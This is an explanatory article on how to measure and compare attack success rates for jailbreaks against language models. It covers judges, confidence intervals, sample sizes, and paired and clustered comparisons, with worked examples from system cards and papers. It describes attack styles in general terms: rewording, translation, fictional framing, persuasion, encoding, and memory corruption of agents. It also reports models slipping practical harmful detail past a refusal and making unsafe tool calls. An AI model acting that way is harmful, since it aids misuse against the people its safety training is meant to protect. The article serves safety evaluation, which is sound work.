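# Comparing attack success rates across models and settings: sample size, uncertainty, decoding, system prompts and number of attempts

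## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a tester gets a language model to comply. Researchers use it to rank attack methods, and developers use it to compare a new model with its predecessors. Both groups cite it when they argue about whether safety training works outside ordinary conversation. People use the name for several different quantities, so two published rates may not be comparable.

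### Requests, attempts and judges

Language models learn to decline harmful requests through refusal training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe traditional refusal training as teaching a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They consider this brittle when users obscure their intent, and poorly suited to biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe but a more detailed one dangerous.

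To check how well the training works, testers send a model a list of requests it should decline. Some lists, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, are public. Others belong to developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. A tester can send each request unchanged or alter it first, for instance by rewording it, translating it or placing it in a story. An alteration that gets past the model's training is called a jailbreak. Each response the tester collects for a request is one attempt.

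Repeated attempts can end differently because models usually generate text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick unlikely options more often, while a temperature near zero makes it almost always pick the most likely one. The response also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message.

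Finally, a judge has to decide whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria. The decision is often not obvious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report published with the model, describes responses that declined an explicit request and then continued into related practical detail. In one, the model would not name a drug dose but described specifically how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many such responses as failures by the model, including ones that discouraged drug use. A rule that searches for refusal phrases might well have passed them.

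### One formula, many numbers

Suppose a tester has *n* requests and draws up to *k* responses to each. Let $y_{it}$ be the response to request $q_i$ on attempt *t*, and let $J(q_i, y_{it})$ equal 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1 \le t \le k} J(q_i, y_{it}).$$

The maximum equals 1 when at least one attempt on the request succeeds. With *k* = 1 the formula gives the single-attempt rate, ASR@1. The rate counts requests, so the word "attack" in its name is a little misleading. Some testers average over attempts instead. For example, Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times and reported the share of refusals across all runs.

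*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on the same 50 AdvBench requests. When one of them, Vicuna-7B, received the requests unaltered, a judge model counted 12 of its 50 responses as successes, so the ASR was 24%. That figure applies to one combination of requests, attack, model settings, number of attempts and judge, and changing any of these can change the ASR substantially.

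With the same model, requests and judge, a persuasion attack raised the rate to 100%, while translation into less common languages lowered it to 6%. The persuasion attack tried five versions of each request, which may explain part of the rise. The number of attempts can matter a great deal even without an attack. Llama 2-7B, another of the three models, gave no successful answers when the researchers sent each unaltered request once. When they sent each one 100 times, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

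Changing the judge had the largest effect. Across all three models, the translation attack scored 96.0% under a rule that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under the judge model, which also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

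Even a single attack can have several success rates, depending on which version is used and how the results are combined. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 36 versions of one encoding attack against Mistral-7B, using 100 HarmBench requests. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests and the average version on about 16%, while each request succeeded with at least one version. A paper could therefore report 81%, 16% or 100% for this attack without making an arithmetic error.

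The model's settings also affect ASR. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm, so the corresponding ASR is 100% minus that rate. For Claude Fable 5.1, the ASR was 5.33% without a system prompt and 0.47% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, with a near-final version of its system prompt. These figures exclude the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, so they are not failure rates for the finished product.

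### The observed rate and the estimand

People who measure an ASR on 50 requests usually want to know how the model would handle requests of that kind, including ones nobody has written yet. Statisticians call the true quantity of interest the estimand and the number computed from data, here the ASR, the estimate.

What it estimates is up to the tester to define. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, propose that testers write down three things beforehand:

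- the success criterion, meaning exactly which responses would count as undesirable;
- the population of harmful requests that the test list stands for;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

With these in place, the estimand for *k* attempts can be written as

$$\alpha_k = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{1 \le t \le k} s(q, y_t) = 1\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of requests and *s* is the true success criterion. The formula closely resembles the one for the ASR. The differences are that the ASR replaces the population with a finite list and the true criterion with a judge, and either replacement can go wrong.

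*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for AI tests in general. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. On a test called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the wider population also carries uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test. For attacks, results on the fixed list are enough to check whether an update fixed a known set of failures, but a claim that one model is safer than another nearly always concerns the wider population of attacks.

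### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give a made-up example in which a new jailbreak scores 65% and an older one 40%. Anyone who calls the new method superior on this basis is generalizing beyond the requests in the test and assuming that the rate captures what "superior" means. They give a two-part sufficient condition for a meaningful comparison.

They call the first part conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the estimands has to make sense. Their analogy is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on standard care. If both figures describe survival after three years, the comparison is reasonable. It would be invalid if the figure for the new treatment described survival after only two years, because the patients on standard care would have had an extra year in which to die. Recruiting more patients would make both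 estimates more precise but would not fix this mismatch.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 jailbreak paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported attack success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B. For each request, the new method drew 392 responses under 49 sampling configurations and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. The rival method got a single response. The two rates therefore measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show which method is more effective.

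Comparisons between types of harm raise a similar problem. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, the adult-content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They would accept such a comparison if both sets of requests reflected what people ask a deployed system. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores across risk areas in its tests of longer conversations, because it grades each area against a separate rubric.

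The other part of the condition is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR must accurately measure its estimand. One threat to validity is a list of "harmful" requests that are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any attack. One was a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR on such a list provides little information about safety, even if the tester collects many responses.

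The judge can also make the measurement invalid. If it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, two equally safe models can receive different rates.

### Three kinds of comparison

Most arguments from ASRs compare two models in one setting, one model in two settings, or the changes that two models show between settings.

Rankings usually compare models in a single setting. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counts as a successful attack, the ASR fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is evidence that the newer model resists that set of attacks better in the setting tested, but it doesn't show how the models compare in other settings.

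Comparing one model in two settings shows whether its behaviour changes with the setting. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that a group of models refused 73% of harmful requests that a user made in text, but only 18% to 25% when the models were controlling a robot, depending on the method of control. The models refused 84% of requests when the text described the situation from the robot's side, so talk of robots cannot explain the drop.

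A comparison of changes shows whether moving to the new setting affects one model more than another. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools, such as a function that starts a bank transfer. The table shows three of their five models under normal tool prompting. The chat column is 100% minus the reported refusal rate.

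| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | +29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | +4.9 |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | −22.1 |

Qwen and Llama have almost the same attack success rate in chat, but with tools their rates are 25 percentage points apart. Nearly all of that gap arises because their rates changed by different amounts between the two settings.

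The chat and tool columns measure different things, so Command R's lower rate with tools doesn't show that tools make it safer. The chat column counts any response that fails to refuse, while the tool column counts only calls that break one of 20 fixed rules. A model that answers in text without calling a tool therefore passes the tool test automatically. Command R called a tool for just 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Gupta and colleagues attribute its low rate partly to how seldom it uses tools.

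### Why changes between settings bear on transfer

Refusal training takes place mostly in ordinary chat. Transfer is the extent to which its effect also appears in settings that the training did not cover. Ranking two models in chat does not measure transfer, so the debate about it relies on comparisons between settings. Three settings other than ordinary chat come up most often.

Rephrased requests keep the harmful aim but change the wording or framing. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that, across several domains, the failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or roleplay.

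Multilingual tests put the request in another language. An overall rate that pools seven languages, like the one in Anthropic's system cards, cannot show whether refusals weaken in any one of them, so each language needs its own rate. Using the same procedure in every language does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need a common definition of toxicity but different procedures for detecting it.

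Agentic tests let the model act, by calling tools, writing and running code or operating a computer. They often use different requests from chat tests as well as a different setting. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of prompts in Anthropic's general chat test without a system prompt, and the same underlying model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The coding test used 61 cybersecurity requests, included a system prompt and counted refusals rather than harmless responses, so the four-point difference doesn't measure how much safe behavior fails to carry over from chat to coding.

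Matched requests remove some of these problems, but a higher rate in one setting than in another still does not show how much refusal training contributed in either. Comparing Qwen with Llama does not show this either, because the models differ in much besides their refusal training. Comparing a model with a version of itself that has received extra refusal training is more informative. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment of this sort, in which the researchers trained models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. Afterwards, the rate at which three models called a tool for harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. These were single runs, and other runs were inconclusive, so the researchers conclude that text refusals can sometimes transfer to tool use but do not control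 it reliably.

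## How many prompts does a comparison need?

Vicuna-7B's attack success rate of 24% on unaltered AdvBench requests came from 12 successes in 50. Another 50 requests of the same kind would probably have produced a somewhat different count. The size of this chance variation depends mostly on the number of requests, and it limits how small a difference between two models the test can detect.

The calculation is simplest when the tester draws each request independently from the population of interest, makes one attempt on it and has a judge that makes no mistakes. Few real tests meet all these conditions. For example, running one request ten times provides less information about the population than running ten different requests. Still, the simple case gives a good idea of how many requests a comparison needs.

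### The margin of error for one rate

In the simple case, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. If *s* of *n* requests succeed, the observed rate is $\hat{p} = s/n$. Its standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

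The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. With 50 successes in 100 requests, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so halving the margin from about 10 points to 5 takes four times as many requests.

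The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies using this distribution for large samples, but the approximation is poor when there are few successes or few failures. If no request succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which would mean the true rate is known exactly. With one success in 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a rate cannot be negative.

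Both symptoms appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In the single-turn child-safety results, Anthropic gives a margin for every rate except those at exactly 0% or 100%. One rate is 0.12% with a margin of 0.15 points, so its interval extends below zero.

A more serious problem is that the intervals miss the true rate too often. Suppose a model's true ASR is 2% and the tester uses 50 requests. About 36% of such tests will find no successes, and each of them will produce an interval of exactly 0% to 0%. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

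Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this problem for 100 true rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which testers compute by repeatedly resampling their data, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

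### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate in turn, calculates the standard error from that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \ \pm\ \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

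The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate is, which keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending below 0% or above 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation altogether and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ are the rates at which a result as extreme as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%:

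$$\Pr(X \ge s \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le s \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

When *s* is zero, the lower limit is 0%, and when every request succeeds, the upper limit is 100%. This method guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that start by treating all rates as equally likely. The table compares the methods.

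| Successes / requests | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 12 / 50 | 12.2% to 35.8% | 14.3% to 37.4% | 13.1% to 38.2% |
| 1 / 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 0 / 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 0 / 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the attack success rate is 50%, but it matters a great deal when the rate is close to zero, as it often is for recent models on standard harmful requests.

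### What zero successes can rule out

If the true ASR is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%, so

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

This gives the table's limits of 7.1% for 50 requests and 1.2% for 300. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/*n*, or 6% and 1%. These values are lower because the rule is one-sided and puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval puts only half of it there.

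Kaur (2026) uses the one-sided version in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate what common test sets can establish. A run with no successes on the 520 requests in AdvBench puts the ASR below 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 requests without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no successes on AdvBench 59% of the time.

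Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean run of 520 requests favors a lower ASR over one twice as high. Such a run is about 14 times as likely if the ASR is 0.5% as it is if the ASR is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish between rates this low.

Adding more requests helps only up to a point. If a model fails on average once in 100,000 requests, a test with 100,000 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop using larger benchmarks to prove safety and rely on other kinds of evidence.

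### The sample size for comparing two rates

A comparison usually needs far more data than a limit on one model's rate. Suppose two models have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the tester gives each one its own *n* requests. Both observed rates vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

By convention, testers call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, which happens about 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. The power of a test is the probability of getting a significant difference when the true rates differ by a given amount, and researchers often aim for 80%.

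The required sample size follows from these two choices. The observed difference varies around the true one in roughly a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. To have an 80% chance of clearing the threshold at 1.96, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting $p_1 - p_2$ equal to that and solving for *n* gives

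$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| True rates | Difference (points) | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 20 | about 80 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | about 200 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | about 385 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 | about 680 |
| 3% and 5% | 2 | about 1,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | about 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.5 | about 4,700 |

The size of the difference has the greatest effect because the formula squares it. For the same difference in points, low rates need fewer requests than rates near 50%, as the two 10-point rows show. But differences between low rates are also small, so comparing two fairly safe models takes the most data. A tester doesn't know the true rates in advance and has to guess them, perhaps from the previous model's rate and the smallest change that would matter.

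Common test sets have far fewer prompts than the larger numbers call for. The next table applies the formulas to several of these sets. The first row is the 50-request AdvBench subset behind the Vicuna result, and the second is MaliciousInstruct, which Chouldechova and colleagues used in their own sampling experiments. The last column shows how high a second model's attack success rate must be for the statistical test to have 80% power to distinguish it from a rate of 10%.

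| Test set | Requests | Margin at 50% (points) | Upper limit after zero successes | Distinguishable from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench subset | 50 | ±13.9 | 7.1% | 32% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | ±9.8 | 3.6% | 25% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±5.5 | 1.2% | 18% |
| HarmBench | 400 | ±4.9 | 0.9% | 17% |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±4.3 | 0.7% | 16% |

Differences are harder to detect between models that already refuse nearly everything. Kaur simulated comparisons in which a new model cuts the ASR from 1% to 0.5%. The test detected this improvement 22.6% of the time with as many prompts as AdvBench has, and 18.7% of the time with as many as HarmBench has.

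These figures apply to whole test sets, but testers often split a set into categories. If 500 requests are divided equally among ten categories, a claim that a model got worse at refusing fraud requests is based on only 50 requests.

Small tests also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. With 50 requests per model and true rates of 10% and 20%, the power is about 29%. An observed difference usually has to reach about 14 points to be significant, but the true difference is only 10. Most significant results therefore overstate the difference, and researchers are most likely to publish significant results.

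Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a false alarm in *Phantom Gains*. They trained a language model on its own answers to mathematics problems and checked whether this made it refuse fewer harmful requests. With 10 prompts, refusals fell by 10 points, but with 50 the effect disappeared. Three repetitions then showed falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point fall was significant.

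Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. They did not claim that the training was harmless, since a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small. They put the cost of sizing the test properly at about $2.

Testers can often use fewer prompts than the table suggests if they give both models the same ones. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of that variation.

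### A perfect score against 99.33%

The Claude Opus 5 system card reports a difference too small to interpret. Anthropic tests its models on 300 election-related prompts that violate its usage policy, such as requests for help with voter manipulation. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 and three other models gave harmless responses 100% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 did so 99.33% of the time. The ASRs are therefore 0% and 0.67%, a difference of two failures per 300 responses.

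Suppose Opus 5 and Fable 5 are equally safe and produce two failures between them. Each failure is equally likely to come from either model, so both will come from the same model about half the time. A two-to-zero split therefore provides no basis for ranking them.

The intervals also overlap, so the true order could easily be the reverse of the observed one. Opus 5 had zero failures in 300, which is compatible with a true ASR as high as 1.2%. Fable 5 had two in 300, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.1% to 2.4%. Even if the true rates were exactly 0% and 0.67%, a test would need about 1,200 prompts per model to detect the difference with 80% power.

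Anthropic seems to have run each prompt more than once. Opus 5 had a refusal rate of 0.17% on the 300 benign election prompts in the same test, which is less than one in 300 but matches one in 600. Anthropic also says it combines runs with the model's "thinking" setting on and off. It is safer to treat 300 as the sample size, because a second run of the same prompt adds less information than a new prompt would. Even 600 fully independent runs per model wouldn't establish the ranking. If Fable 5 failed four of them and Opus 5 failed none, equally safe models would still produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight.

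Anthropic's table nevertheless shows the best score in each column in bold. A note below it says that the bolding does not account for the margin of error.

A small test can still detect a large difference. On 112 harmful computer-use tasks in the same system card, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 if we treat the tasks as independent and the two models' results as separate samples. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement on tasks like these, but its size remains quite uncertain.

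### What the interval leaves out

These calculations describe the error from using a limited number of requests. They assume that the requests are a fair sample of the harm the tester cares about. If they are not, adding more requests of the same kind narrows the interval without moving it closer to the right answer.

If 100 of the 500 supposedly harmful requests in a list are actually fine to answer, a model that answers those 100 and refuses the other 400 has behaved perfectly. Yet its measured ASR is 20%, with a Wilson interval of 16.7% to 23.7%, far above the correct value of zero.

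Something like this happened with the 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues checked. A model could properly answer many of them. The study that introduced the requests had reported that attacks succeeded most often on political activities, more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because the political requests were so weak.

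Most of the requests were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, and didn't name a candidate or an audience. A model can answer yes to such a question without producing anything that breaks the policy. In three cases, Llama 3's response was only a request for more information. The category was also very small. A rate of 80% on ten requests has a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%, so the original claim would have been weakly supported even if the ten requests had been well chosen.

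The choice of requests can also reverse a comparison, even when all of them are harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions further trained on harmless data. The version trained on GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems, gave harmful responses much less often than the original on the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

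One remedy is to base the prompts on what people actually ask. Anthropic says its election prompts reflect patterns in real usage, which makes them more relevant than invented ones, though outsiders cannot check how closely they match. Public benchmarks don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

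Kaur acknowledges that this finding has limited bearing on safety, because most ordinary users are not attackers. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday traffic and still resemble real attacks. Checking whether it resembles them would take a large public collection of real attack attempts, and Kaur knows of none.

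## How is the uncertainty of a difference computed when prompts are shared or repeated?

The sample sizes given so far assume that each model gets its own set of requests and answers each one once. In practice, testers tend to send every model the same requests and often run each one several times. Both practices change the standard error of a difference.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

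Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when chance alone would rarely produce the gap between their ASRs. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the ASRs were 6.25% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.30% for Claude Opus 4.8, with Wilson intervals of 3.1% to 12.3% and 12.2% to 26.5%. Two equally safe models would produce a gap this large only about 0.5% of the time. Because the intervals overlap slightly, a reader who relied on the common practice of checking for overlap would attribute the gap to chance.

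The better method is to compute an interval for the difference itself:

$$(\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B)\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

The difference is significant if this interval excludes zero, as the one of about 4 to 20 points for the computer-use tasks does.

The overlap rule is stricter because it adds the two margins of error, as if both errors were always large and in opposite directions. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, although a difference of 2.77 is already significant. The rule gives false alarms about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, but it also misses more real differences, reducing the power of a test designed for 80% to about 50%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating models, nevertheless recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap.

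Checking whether one model's rate lies inside the other's interval is too lenient a test for a difference, because it ignores the uncertainty in the first rate. If the true rates are equal and the standard errors are too, this check wrongly indicates a difference about 17% of the time.

The formula also extends to comparing changes between settings. In the tool-use experiment by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen's rate rose by 24.8 points more than Llama's from chat to tools. That figure combines four rates, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their four squared standard errors. If each rate comes from all 384 requests and the four samples are independent, the interval is roughly 16 to 34 points.

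### Pairing results by request

When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analyzing the differences. The paper brought this standard method to language-model testing. Later researchers have mostly measured how much it helps and extended it to more than two models.

Let $a_i$ equal 1 if the attack on request *i* succeeds against model A and 0 if it fails, let $b_i$ be the same for model B, and let $d_i = a_i - b_i$. The standard error of the average difference $\bar{d}$ is

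$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}.$$

This is usually smaller than the unpaired standard error because

$$\text{Var}(a-b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same requests.

Suppose the same 100 requests succeed 20 times against model A and 12 times against model B, as follows:

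| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 10 | 10 |
| A does not comply | 2 | 78 |

The difference is 8 points. The unpaired interval runs from −2 to 18 points, so it includes zero. The paired interval runs from about 1 to 15.

McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion more directly. It sets aside the 88 requests on which the models agree, because they provide no evidence about which model is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. With *b* disagreements in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

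$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(10-2)^2}{12} = 5.33,$$

which gives a p-value of 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally safe. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate that probability exactly, as for 12 tosses of a fair coin. The exact value is 0.04.

The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the models' results are correlated. In an example by Miller with a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third, as much as adding 50% more questions would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found about the same gain for six small open models on 1,497 exam questions, where pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Even so, five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing.

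Pairing requires results for each request, which developers rarely publish, and both models must face the same requests. Even on a shared benchmark, models may be scored on different requests. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether attackers could corrupt what an AI agent remembers. They calculated each model's ASR only on the questions it answered properly without the attack, so every model had its own set. They warn that the resulting rates do not directly rank the models by safety. A paired comparison would have to use only the questions that qualified for both models.

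### Clustered results

Two responses to the same request usually resemble each other more than responses to different requests do. Statisticians call this clustering. It also arises when a tester translates one request into several languages, paraphrases it or fills in the same template with different words.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the strength of the resemblance. For repeated runs, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests. If ρ is 0, another run of an old request is worth as much as a new request. If ρ is 1, every run of a request ends the same way, so repeating it adds nothing. With *m* responses per request, treating all responses as independent understates the variance of the ASR by a factor called the design effect:

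$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of responses by this factor gives the effective sample size. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor.

Miller measured the effect on several tests using Anthropic's models. One test, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, so they provided about as much information as 700 independent questions. The ratio was 3.05 on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 on another reading test. Multilingual ASRs may have the same problem as MGSM, since testers often translate a single list of requests.

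Cluster-robust standard errors correct for this without a separate estimate of ρ. For *N* score differences in clusters *c*, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{j \in c}(d_{cj}-\bar{d})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. When every request has the same number of runs, this method is nearly the same as averaging each request's runs and treating the averages as the data.

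The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The tester randomly draws as many requests as the original test had, with replacement, keeps all of both models' responses to each one, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it to keep paraphrases of one question together.

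Agent tests can have more than one level of clustering. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish scenarios, instances of a scenario and repeated samples. Whole scenarios are the right units to resample for a claim about new scenarios.

An evaluation may have very few clusters of related conversations. Anthropic's longer election conversations come from 12 scenarios, each run ten times with different simulated users. Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, with a stated margin of 4 points. Treating all 120 conversations as independent would give a margin of about 5 points, so Anthropic's figure doesn't appear to allow for clustering. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the margin would be about 16 points. The right margin for new scenarios is probably between 5 and 16 points, but 12 clusters are too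 few to estimate it reliably.

### The Claude Code test

In the same system card's Claude Code test, whether the difference between two models is significant depends on whether the analysis accounts for clustering. The test ran 61 malicious requests ten times each. Opus 5 refused 89.00% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37%. Anthropic gives no margin of error. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 610, so the exact number of runs is unclear.

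| Treatment of the data | Standard error (points) | z | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 independent runs per model | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 6.6 |
| 61 observations per model | 5.3 | 0.6 | −6.9 to 13.7 |

Here *z* is the difference of 3.37 points divided by its standard error. Sonnet 5 is just statistically significantly better at refusing if the 610 runs are treated as independent, but if each prompt counts as one observation, the data are compatible with either model being much better.

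Counting each prompt once is the most pessimistic treatment, because it assumes that all ten runs of a prompt end the same way. But even an intraclass correlation of 0.01 brings *z* below 1.96, and the result is no longer significant. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for 16 models on programming problems and found a median of 0.744. At that value, *z* would be about 0.7.

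These calculations ignore pairing, and accounting for it could make the comparison much more precise. The gap amounts to about 20 runs out of 610. If Sonnet 5 always refused two prompts that Opus 5 never refused, and the models matched on the other 59, the difference would rest on two prompts, which is too few to rank the models. If Sonnet 5 refused one more run than Opus 5 on each of 20 prompts, and never refused fewer on any other, the evidence for a real difference would be very strong. Both patterns give the same published percentages, so only the results for each prompt could show how strong the evidence is.

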